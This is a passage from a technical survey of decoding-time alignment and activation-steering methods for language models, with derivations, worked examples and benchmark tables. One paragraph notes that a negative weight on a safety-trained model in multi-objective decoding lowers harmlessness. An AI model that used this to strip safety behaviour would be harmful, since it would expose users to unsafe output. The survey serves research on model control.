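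$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

Setting *λ* to 0 gives the reference model and setting it to 1 gives the trained model. Values in between weaken the effect of training, and a value of 2 gives the model that training with half the KL penalty would have produced. The calculation needs no reward model.

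Suppose *β* is 1 and a prompt has only three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reward factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by the total of 2.15 gives the trained model's probabilities, 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Setting *λ* = 2 squares the reward factors, giving 1, 7.39 and 54.6.

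| *λ* | Equivalent *β* | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 |

Increasing *λ* from 1 to 2 raises the expected reward by half but more than triples the divergence from the reference model.

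The derivation assumes that training used a KL penalty and reached the optimum. *β*/*λ* has no meaning for the many reasoning models trained without a penalty. A developer can still mix such a model with its reference model, but can learn what a given *λ* does only by testing it.

### Why mixing token by token is only approximate

The formula applies to whole responses, and nobody can list every possible response to compute the normalising constant. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the same mixture to each token. If *h*<sub>β</sub> and *h*<sub>ref</sub> are the two models' logits at a given step, the software samples from

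$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\,h_{\beta} + (1-\lambda)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

This differs from the exact answer. Under the whole-response formula, the probability of the next token has an additional factor that depends on everything that could follow it:

$$F(y_{\le t}) = \sum_{\text{continuations } c} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x, y_{\le t})^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_{\beta}(c \mid x, y_{\le t})^{\lambda}$$

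Token-by-token mixing leaves out this factor, *F*. This does no harm when *λ* is 0 or 1, or when the two models assign the same probabilities to everything that comes after the token, because *F* is then 1. When *λ* is above 1, *F* is largest for tokens after which the models' probabilities differ most, and those tokens can be the ones that lead to the best responses.

In the three-response example, suppose the first and third responses begin with token A and the second begins with token B. The reference model picks A with probability 0.70, and the trained model picks it with probability 0.62, because training has made the poor first response less likely. Mixing the first token at *λ* = 2 lowers this probability further, to 0.54, but the exact distribution gives A a probability of 0.73, because the third response, which is the best, also begins with A. Token-by-token mixing gives the three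 responses probabilities of 0.05, 0.46 and 0.48, compared with 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 under the exact distribution, and the expected reward is 1.43 instead of 1.59. At *λ* = 0.5 the error is much smaller, with the second response getting 0.34 instead of 0.36.

To test how much this matters in practice, Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts, using policy-gradient reinforcement learning with *β* at 0.1. They generated summaries at six values of *λ* from 0.5 to 10, and also trained a separate model at each equivalent *β*. They then used PaLM 2, a larger Google model, to compare the summaries on 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, even at values of *λ* above 1. With both methods, some higher values of *λ* gave better summaries, which showed that the original penalty had been too strong.

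A second measure was less favourable. It checked how often each model assigned a higher average log probability to the summary that people preferred, and the gap between mixed and retrained models widened as *λ* rose. Liu and colleagues recommend using the mixture to find a promising *β* and then retraining once at that value, which also removes the need to keep running two models.

The method takes twice the time and memory per token. It also needs both checkpoints, with the same vocabulary, which is realistic for many open models but not for customers of commercial ones. At high *λ* the text breaks down. When someone asked Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, how to make a fake credit card, it refused fluently at *λ* = 1, but at *λ* = 10 its refusal had misspelled and run-together words. A PaLM 2 model was trained with RLHF to rewrite arguments without adding new claims. At *λ* = 5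 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. Multiplying the difference between the two models' logits probably also multiplies accidental differences, including those on tokens that neither model would normally choose.

### Combining models trained for different objectives

The same algebra can combine several rewards. Suppose a developer trains one model for each objective, all from the same reference model and with the same *β*. Raising each model's probabilities to the power of its preference weight and multiplying them gives

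$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\right)$$

The weights sum to one, so the powers of *π*<sub>ref</sub> combine into a single *π*<sub>ref</sub>, and the result is the optimal policy for the weighted reward. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this method multi-objective decoding (MOD) in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. At each step, MOD averages the models' logits, weighted by *w*, and picks the highest-scoring token. Rewarded soups, covered in the previous section, averages the models' parameters instead, and Shi and colleagues prove that those averages do not always include the best policy.

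On LLaMA 2 7B models trained with PPO for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD gave better compromises than parameter averaging for every pair of objectives, and a 12.8% higher overall reward when all three counted equally. A model trained for a specific weighting of the objectives still balanced harmlessness against humour better than MOD, but a developer would have to train a new one whenever the weighting changed.

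MOD needs no reward model during generation, but every token requires a pass through one model per objective. If the models are low-rank adapters on a shared base, they take up much less memory. MOD's token-by-token averaging has the same gap as realignment, and errors also arise if any of the models was not trained to its optimum. Users can set the weights outside the intended range. With two Alpaca 7B models trained with a form of DPO, lowering the weight on the safer model from 0 to −4 reduced the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9. Anyone who can run the models can therefore make the output less safe by giving a negative weight to one trained for safety.

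### Best-of-N

In best-of-N sampling, a reward model usually chooses among the *N* responses. The method doesn't need access to probabilities, so it works with any model that returns text. In the three-response example, best-of-4 returns the first response only if all four attempts produce it (probability 0.6⁴, or 0.13). It returns the third response if at least one attempt produces it (0.34), and the second in the remaining cases (0.53). The expected reward is 1.21.

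Generation costs *N* times as much, and users see nothing until all *N* responses are complete. The gains also slow down. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, estimate the KL divergence from the original model as

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is 0.64 for 4 attempts and 1.84 for 16, and reaching 3 takes about 54. The slow growth is useful because every candidate is something the model would plausibly have written, which limits how far the method can exploit errors in the reward model. But if the model produces a suitable response only once in a thousand attempts, 16 attempts will include one only 1.6% of the time. Models trained with reinforcement learning may also benefit less, because their responses vary less and the candidates therefore include fewer real alternatives.

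### The problem of judging unfinished text

Steering a single response as it is written would avoid generating *N* of them, but it requires estimating how good an unfinished text will turn out to be. Ordinary reward models learn from complete responses, so they may give a low score to a careful partial explanation because it lacks a conclusion, or a high score to a confident opening that leads to a mistake. *TreeBoN* (2024) compared scores for the first third of a response with scores for the whole and found little correlation, even when the cut came at the end of a complete unit of meaning.

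ARGS, a 2024 method, scores partial text with ordinary reward models, which are trained on complete responses. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) found that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses grew longer. Transfer-Q instead extends the text for each candidate token before scoring it, which is slow. Other methods train a model to score unfinished text directly.

RAD, from Deng and Raffel, trains a small reward model on texts that people have labelled for an attribute such as toxicity, with scores from 0 to 1. The reward model learns to predict the full text's score after each token. Later predictions count more in training, so the last prediction in a 20-token text has 20 times the weight of the first. During generation, RAD considers only the *k* most likely next tokens, scores the text with each one added, and adds *λ* times the score to that token's logit. At *λ* = 10, if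 one token scores 0.1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 2.7.

The reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can store its earlier computations and process just the new token for each candidate. The amount of computation is therefore proportional to *k* times the length of the text, rather than *k* times the square of the length, though the stored computations take up memory for every candidate. In tests with GPT-2 Large, RAD balanced low toxicity and fluency better than earlier reweighting methods and did about as well as methods that retrained the model, including PPO. But each continuation was at most 20 tokens long, so these tests provide little evidence about how well the reward model judges an early part of a long answer.

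### Controlled decoding

The labelled texts used to train a scorer like RAD's may continue differently from how the language model would continue them. Controlled decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, addresses this with a value function, which estimates the average reward if the original model finishes the text from its current point:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest of } y \,\sim\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

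The value of a finished text is its reward, and the value of an unfinished one is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the original model's probabilities. Training adjusts each prediction toward this weighted average of the next predictions. It can therefore learn from existing texts, although it needs the original model's probabilities. FUDGE instead trains on the outcome of each text, which gives an unbiased estimate only if the language model itself wrote those texts.

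The software can then use the value function in two ways. The token-by-token version samples from

$$\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\big(\lambda\,V(x, y_{\le t})\big)$$

and needs one pass of the value function per token. The blockwise version samples *K* continuations of *M* tokens each, keeps the one with the highest value, and continues from there. It costs about as much as best-of-*K*, but the user waits for only *M* tokens at a time rather than a whole response.

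Even a perfect value function would not reproduce the trained policy, because it averages rewards. The average undervalues an opening that usually leads to a poor response but occasionally to the best one. In the three-response example, texts that begin with A have an average reward of 0.29 under the reference model, and texts that begin with B have a reward of 1. At *λ* = 1, controlled decoding picks A 53% of the time, whereas the model trained at *β* = 1 picks it 62%.

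The main experiment aimed to make replies in Reddit conversations safer. Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, both as the language model and as the starting point for the value function. The methods used one reward model, and a larger one was used only to evaluate the results. At a given KL divergence, the token-by-token versions of controlled decoding and FUDGE offered little improvement in safety over the baselines. The blockwise versions, with blocks of 32 tokens, improved safety substantially but did not match best-of-*K*.

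The value function ranked complete responses poorly. Given two, it identified the one that people considered safer 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the reward model used to train it and 50% for guessing. Some of the token-by-token gains appeared only under the reward model used for steering, not under the independent one, which suggests that the method was partly exploiting the first model's errors. When the reward was simply the length of the reply, which a program can measure without error, blockwise controlled decoding matched best-of-*K*.

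### Rewards for individual tokens

GenARM avoids a separate value function by building the reward out of token scores from the start. Its *autoregressive reward model* is a language model *π<sub>r</sub>* whose log probabilities serve as rewards:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training uses ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected responses and adjusts the token scores until the preferred response has the higher total. During generation, the software multiplies the main model's probability for each token by *π<sub>r</sub>* raised to the power 1/*β*. One pass through each model scores every token in the vocabulary.

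Xu and colleagues prove that any reward for complete responses can be turned into a log probability by subtracting a constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting this constant does not change which policy is optimal, so restricting rewards to this form excludes no optimal policy. GenARM's token-by-token sampling can still differ from the optimal policy over whole responses, because GenARM also normalises the probabilities at each step.

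Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on a LLaMA 7B model that had supervised training but no reinforcement learning. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts with answers from the same model trained with DPO. The win rates count a tie as half a win, and the times are for a 7B model with a reward model of the same size.

| Method | How it scores unfinished text | Win rate against DPO | Seconds per 128 tokens |
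|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | Ordinary reward model on the partial text | 26.9% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q | Extends each of 10 candidates by 20 tokens first | 33.7% | 130.5 |
| CARDS | Ordinary reward model on short segments | 41.9% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | Reward model trained to score tokens | 51.4% | 7.3 |

GenARM matched DPO and was the fastest of the four methods. Transfer-Q took 18 times as long and did badly, probably because the 20 tokens it adds before scoring rarely complete an answer, so its reward model was still scoring partial text.

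A small reward model can also guide a much larger language model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, GenARM gave the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model more than 70% of the improvement from DPO training. It also did better than best-of-16, which requires the large model to generate 16 responses. Xu and colleagues tested only general preferences, not reasoning tasks such as maths and coding, so these results may not carry over to models that reason for thousands of tokens before answering.

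GenARM handles several objectives by training a reward model for each and weighting their scores by *w*. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that separately trained reward models can conflict when combined. PARM instead trains a single reward model that takes *w* as an input. Each training step draws a random *w*, uses it to set part of a low-rank adapter, and weights the training losses by it. The same pairing of setting and objective made LambdaMix adjustable. As *UniARM* (2026) describes the difference, GenARM combines the outputs of several models, while PARM combines parts of one model's parameters.

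Lin and colleagues compared the methods on LLaMA 2 7B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. They used 1.1-billion-parameter reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and tested 36 sets of weights. The version of MOD they tested applies the preferences of three small DPO models to the larger model.

| Method | Small models needed | Hypervolume | Average weighted reward | Seconds per 512 tokens |
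|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD, with small models | 3 | 42.9 | 0.92 | 59.0 |
| GenARM | 3 | 44.4 | 0.93 | 48.4 |
| PARM | 1 | 82.1 | 1.42 | 39.0 |

PARM clearly gave higher rewards on this RLHF-trained model. But like hypervolume, the average weighted reward doesn't measure control alone, since it would also rise if every response improved, even if changing the weights had no effect. Using one reward model instead of three saved only about a fifth of the time, because the 7-billion-parameter model accounts for most of the computation.

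*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that recalculates the objectives' weights for each block of text to favor whichever objective is doing worst, so users don't have to supply them. Generation took less than 4.5% longer than with comparable controlled-decoding methods. The worst-case reward was consistently higher than with equal weights, but it declined under both approaches as the number of objectives rose toward ten.

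### Searching ahead

A ten-word limit or a list of required keywords applies only to the finished sentence, and an ordinary reward model is also more reliable when the text is nearly complete. DeAL, which Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) developed at Amazon, therefore looks ahead before choosing each token:

1. The language model proposes its *k* most likely next tokens.
2. It continues the text from each one for up to *l* more tokens, always taking the most likely token.
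3. A scoring function *h* rates each extended text. It can be a program that checks a rule or a reward model.
4. The software keeps the candidate token with the highest total score,

$$\log P(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \lambda\,h(x, y_{\le t+l})$$

and discards the continuations.

This method works with any scoring function and needs no further training, but it requires a lot of computation. In the keyword experiments, *k* was 10 and *l* was 32, so choosing one token could require generating 320 others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows generation and leave speeding it up to future work.

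The main experiment for models trained with reinforcement learning used Dolly v2, a 3-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues used the same reward model, which scored helpfulness and harmlessness, both to train Dolly with RLHF and to guide DeAL's search. The figures are the shares of responses that met each standard.

| | Harmless answers to harmful questions | Helpful answers to ordinary requests |
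|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33% | 43% |
| RLHF | 80% | 70% |
| DeAL | 83% | 53% |
| RLHF and DeAL | 93% | 70% |

Search alone was about as good as RLHF at preventing harmful answers but much worse at producing helpful ones. Adding search to the RLHF model raised harmlessness by 13 points without reducing helpfulness, so training had not achieved all the improvement possible with the reward model.

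Search can only choose among the tokens that the model proposes. In a test of DeAL, Falcon 7B had to write summaries of at most ten words. When the prompt asked for a short summary and no search was used, only 16% of summaries met the limit and 79% were factually faithful. With DeAL's search and no mention of the limit in the prompt, 44% met it, but only 48% were faithful. Huang and colleagues found that the five candidate tokens at each step seldom led to a good short summary unless the prompt had asked for one. With both the prompt and the search, 73% met the limit and 72% were faithful.

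### Contrasting prompts

A language model can also supply the signal without a reward model or another trained version of itself. Drift, the method of Kim and colleagues, runs a small language model under a plain prompt such as "You are an AI assistant" and again under one that names an attribute, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant". The difference between the two sets of logits shows which tokens the attribute favours, and the software adds a multiple of it to the main model's logits:

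$$h = h_{\text{main}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i\,\big(h_i - h_{\text{base}}\big)$$

Here *h*<sub>base</sub> comes from the plain prompt, *h<sub>i</sub>* from the prompt for attribute *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the user's weight for that attribute, which can be negative.

Drift estimates these weights from pairs of responses in which the user preferred one. For each attribute, it measures how much more the attribute prompt raises the log probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Attributes with larger differences get larger weights. This needs no gradient-based training. With 50 examples, it predicted a user's other choices with 70% accuracy, better than a reward model trained on 500. Kim and colleagues started with 41 candidate attributes and used the seven with the largest weights for generation. Generating each token therefore takes one pass of the main model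 and eight of the small one.

*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two prompts for each objective, one written to promote it and one to work against it. It reports a better range of trade-offs between objectives than earlier methods gave.

Both methods have little to amplify if a model's probabilities barely change when the prompt asks for an attribute. Amplification also strengthens any side effects of the prompt. If the word "emotional" makes answers longer, a stronger setting will make them both more emotional and longer.

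### Word statistics instead of a second model

The signal that takes the least compute is a table of token counts. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, which counts how often each token appears in texts with and without an attribute and computes a log-odds score that discounts rare tokens. At each step, SWAI takes the model's most likely candidates and adds a fixed amount to the logits of those with the highest scores. This requires one table lookup per candidate.

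When Llama 3.1 8B was used to rewrite texts at one of three reading levels, GPT-4o judged that 84.5% of the texts had the requested level with SWAI, compared with 37.1% with prompting and 39.0% with GeDi. DExperts scored 35.1%, which is close to chance and similar to its result on sentiment in Lorandi and Belz's re-run. For three levels of politeness, SWAI scored 77.2% and prompting 56.7%, although perplexity rose from 18.6 to 25.9. SWAI cannot take context into account, so it would favour "please" even in a sarcastic sentence.

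An and colleagues used a Llama model that had only been pre-trained, which makes prompting look weaker than it would with a chat model. A fixed bias may also have less effect after reinforcement learning, because training often concentrates probability on fewer tokens. Adding 1.5 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 4.5. This raises a probability of 40% to 75%, but if training has reduced the token's probability to 1%, the same bias raises it only to about 4%.

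## Steering through internal activations

Activation steering changes a model's computation by altering the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, whereas reweighting adjusts the output probabilities after the network has computed them.

### Making a steering vector

A token's activation at a given layer is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer takes the list as input and adds its own result to it, so a change made halfway through the network affects every later layer.

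A steering vector is a list of the same length. The simplest recipe, called difference in means, has four steps:

1. Collect texts with the attribute and texts without it that are otherwise as similar as possible.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Average each set and subtract the second average from the first.
4. During generation, add the difference, multiplied by a strength *s*, to the activation of each new token.

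If *h* is an activation, the vector *v* and the edit are

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + s\,v$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 5) on formal texts and (2, 2) on casual ones. The steering vector would be the difference, (1, 3), and adding it at *s* = 0.5 would change an activation of (4, 1) to (4.5, 2.5). A negative *s* moves activations in the casual direction.

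The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as their subject matter. Anything else that differs between them stays in the vector, so if the formal texts are also longer, the vector may lengthen answers too. The method also assumes that the attribute corresponds roughly to one direction in activation space. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues that steering needs this to hold only approximately.

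Steering vectors usually work best about halfway through the network, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026). At the last layer they can do little more than favour particular tokens, as Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They froze the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used RLVR on maths problems to train one vector at one layer. A vector at the last layer produced over half the improvement that came from training the whole model. It mainly made answers begin with "To", and adding "To" to the end of the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain.

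Sinii and colleagues also moved vectors between related models. Vectors trained on the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain from its own vectors. Vectors from the maths version made the instruction-tuned model worse. A developer who trains a model further should therefore recompute its vectors, or at least test them again.

### How vectors compare with instructions

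*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning. Its concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", come in sets of 500, with 144 training examples per concept. The model has to follow an unrelated instruction while including the concept in its answer. A language model then scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 on how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

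For the prompting baseline, another language model writes an instruction for each concept. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once, and steering with them means setting one feature to a high value. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with edits at layer 20, prompting scored 1.075, difference in means 0.322, and sparse autoencoders 0.191. Prompting beat almost every activation method. The main exception was LoReFT, which trains a more flexible edit and scored 0.701 on Gemma 2 2B, against 0.698 for prompting.

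The comparison gives prompting an advantage, because instruction-tuned models are trained extensively to follow prompts but not to respond to vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, raise this point and also show that sparse autoencoders can do much better than AxBench suggested. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a strength for each feature separately. With these changes, features from several forums scored about as well as AxBench's fine-tuned adapters, though still below prompting. They also found that the judge had given a concept score of 0 to some answers about the requested topic. They still describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

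Prompting's lead also depends on the attribute. AxBench takes its concepts from sparse autoencoder features, and many of them are narrow topics that are easy to name in a prompt. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) presents a newer method that derives its edits from a subspace of the activations. On AxBench, this method beat the best competing activation method by 48% to 70%, but prompting still scored higher. On tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion, it beat prompting with all three models. This may be because an instruction like "be truthful" is harder for a model to follow than one like "mention apple trees".

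### Training a vector to add and remove a concept

Difference in means describes how two sets of texts differ, but it produces a vector without measuring the vector's effect on an answer. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a method called reference-free preference steering (RePS) to train the vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction. Each pair contains an ordinary answer, *y*, and one that includes the concept, *y<sup>c</sup>*.

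An earlier method, BiPO, applied a form of DPO to such pairs of concept and ordinary answers. Its loss depends on how much the vector raises the probability of the concept answer relative to the ordinary one, compared with the unsteered model. Wu and colleagues suggest that this comparison keeps the steered model too close to the original when the concept is unusual. For example, the unsteered model is extremely unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question.

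Suppose the unsteered model gives the ordinary answer a log probability of −50 and the concept answer −88, and training the steering vector changes these to −60 and −68. The concept answer has gained 30 relative to the ordinary one. With BiPO's weight of 0.1 and the vector at full strength, the loss is only 0.05, which leaves little for further training to reduce. But the ordinary answer is still about 3,000 (*e*<sup>8</sup>) times as likely as the concept answer.

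RePS compares the steered probabilities directly:

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{k}{|y^{c}|}\log \pi_{s}(y^{c}\mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_{s}(y\mid x)$$

Here *π<sub>s</sub>* is the model with the vector added at strength *s*, and |*y*| is the length of an answer in tokens. The weight *k* is the difference between the two answers' log probabilities in the unsteered model, or 1 if that difference is less than 1. In the example, *k* is 38. If both answers are 100 tokens long, Δ<sup>+</sup> is 38 × (−0.68) + 0.60, or about −25. The loss is −log σ(Δ<sup>+</sup>), where σ is the logistic function. It is then about 25, so training keeps changing the vector. Computing *k* still requires the unsteered model, so "reference-free" means only that the loss no longer rewards staying close to that model.

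The second half of the objective trains removal. It reverses the preference, so that the ordinary answer should win, and takes out whatever part of the activation points along the vector:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(0,\; h\cdot v)}{\lVert v \rVert^{2}}\,v$$

With the earlier vector (1, 3), this changes (4, 1) to (3.3, −1.1), which has no component along that vector. Training minimises −log σ(Δ<sup>+</sup>) − log σ(Δ<sup>−</sup>), where Δ<sup>−</sup> is the corresponding difference for removal. The same vector therefore has to promote the concept when added and suppress it when removed. Training also draws *s* at random so that the vector works across a range of strengths.

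Wu and colleagues used 72 pairs of answers per concept. For each concept, they chose the steering strength that worked best on five instructions and tested it on five others. All the models were instruction-tuned. "Ordinary training" means training the vector to predict the concept answers.

| Model and layer | Prompting | Difference in means | Vector, BiPO | Vector, ordinary training | Vector, RePS |
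|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.297 | 0.199 | 0.663 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.178 | 0.173 | 0.568 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.322 | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.580 | 0.624 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.486 | – | – | 1.219 | 1.230 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.547 | – | – | 1.228 | 1.269 |

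RePS produced the best vector in every row but beat prompting only on the smallest model, at layer 10. On the three larger models, it reached 82% to 83% of prompting's score at the better layer. Its advantage over ordinary training also shrank, to 0.011 on the 12B model. The Gemma 3 scores are not directly comparable with the Gemma 2 scores because the Gemma 3 tests used 100 revised concepts and allowed longer answers.

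More flexible edits did not close the gap on large models. On Gemma 3 27B, a low-rank adapter and LoReFT, both trained with RePS, scored 0.982 and 0.436, lower than the single vector. Prompting also suppressed concepts better in ordinary use, scoring 1.258 on the 27B model compared with 1.031 for the vectors. But the vectors withstood adversarial prompts better, as a later section covers.

### Varying the strength from token to token

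An instruction in the prompt also changes activations, through the model's attention layers. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this change by running the same response through a model with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations. With Llama 3.2 3B and an instruction to be sycophantic, the change was large at some tokens and almost absent at others. A constant steering vector adds the same change at every token, including those where the instruction has almost no effect.

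Their method sets the strength at each token from the activation itself:

$$h \leftarrow h + s\,g(h)\,v, \qquad g(h) = \max(0,\; w\cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts *v*, *w* and *b* so that the edited activations match those the instruction produced. It can leave out responses in which the instruction failed, so the method may outperform the prompt it imitates. The method outperformed existing activation methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on steering personas.

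### Combining several vectors

Steering a model to answer formally in Arabic takes two vectors, one for formality and one for Arabic. Adding them often fails, even when each works alone. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested all 126 pairs of nine languages and 14 behaviours, including formality, humour and truthfulness, on nine instruction-tuned models of 2 to 14 billion parameters.

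The problem was the vectors' strengths, since the vectors pointed in largely separate directions and were not simply cancelling each other out. A developer normally tunes each strength with no other vector present, but when two vectors are used together, each acts on activations that the other has already changed in earlier layers. A fixed strength also stays the same when the text already has the attribute.

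Gurgurov and colleagues keep the two vectors fixed and train a gate for each, a small function that computes that vector's strength from the current activation at every layer. They train the gates separately first, then together with both vectors active, on responses that have both attributes. The scores, from 0 to 100, are harmonic means of how well the answers showed each attribute and whether they still addressed the question.

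| Method | Average over nine languages | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 | 26.5 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 | 57.7 |
| Second gate trained with the first held fixed | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| Prompting | 72.4 | 69.2 |

Using the same gates without joint training lowered performance by almost 18 points, which supports the explanation that each gate has to adapt to the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, joint training made the two gates act strongly at the same places more often, frequently with opposite signs, so they were coordinating their effects rather than acting at separate places.

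Steering at constant strength also made the models less capable. On general knowledge and reasoning tests, two Llama models averaged 70.7% unsteered, 41.6% with two constant vectors and 63.9% with two jointly trained gates. The comparison may understate how well constant vectors can work, because Gurgurov and colleagues added them at every layer, while earlier work they cite had more success adding different vectors at different layers.

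The gates beat prompting here, but only the gates were trained on examples of each combination. The main practical drawback is that each new combination needs its own joint training. The behaviour vectors came from English texts alone and still worked in the other languages, so a developer doesn't need a new set of vectors for each language.

### Steering just before the output layer

A constant vector added immediately before the output layer shifts each token's logit by the same amount at every step, much like the table of word scores in the previous section. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, avoid this limitation by using a different vector at each position of the response and computing all of them afresh for each prompt. Their method, MISVO, pursues the same goal as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it adjusts only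 these vectors:

1. Set all the vectors to zero and generate a group of responses.
2. Score each response with a reward model or a program.
3. At each position, move the vector to favour tokens from responses that beat the others in the group, and subtract a penalty for departing from the original model.
4. Generate a new group with the updated vectors and repeat. At the end, return the best response found in any round.

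The penalty has to reflect how much a vector changes the probabilities, which its length alone does not show. If *W* is the output layer's weight matrix and *u* the vector, then for small edits

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{i\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(Wu)_i\big]$$

The right-hand side is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. Suppose a vector raises one token's logit by 0.4 and lowers another's by 0.4. If each token originally has a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.08, close to the exact divergence of 0.074. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the penalty is only 0.003, because the same edit hardly changes what the model generates. Raising every logit equally has no penalty because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

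Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with best-of-N and with AISP, an earlier method that also steers before the output layer. Each method could generate the same number of responses per prompt. These are the average rewards of the best response for 500 prompts from a dataset of human preferences:

| Instruction-tuned model | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
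| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |

On programming problems, MISVO passed a larger share of tests than best-of-N on the smallest model (73.9% versus 70.3%) and on Gemma (76.1% versus 73.9%), but the two methods tied on Llama at 73.3%. In both tasks, the same reward guided the search and scored the result, which may inflate the gains.

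The penalty kept the steered model closer to the original. On LFM2.5, the KL divergence was 47.5 with MISVO, 162 with the same steering and no penalty, and 304 with AISP. MISVO's divergence is still far higher than that of best-of-256, which is about 4.5 by the formula in the previous section, so the method is "minimally invasive" only in a relative sense. The comparison is not exact, because Entesari and colleagues measured their figure on text from the unsteered model. MISVO also needs a lot of compute, since it generates 256 responses per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the larger ones. It is better suited to searching for one very good answer than to controlling tone in a chat product.

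### Steering reasoning models by their later behaviour

A reasoning model may write for pages before it shows an attribute such as refusal or flattery. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* that ordinary steering vectors are poorly suited to this case because they come from texts in which the behaviour has already happened.

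Across four reasoning models and six behaviours, between 23% and 88% of prompts led to different behaviours when the same model answered each prompt ten times. Small differences in the wording of the reasoning could matter. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with one request 70% of the time when its reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to", and 40% when it opened with "Alright, so I need to".

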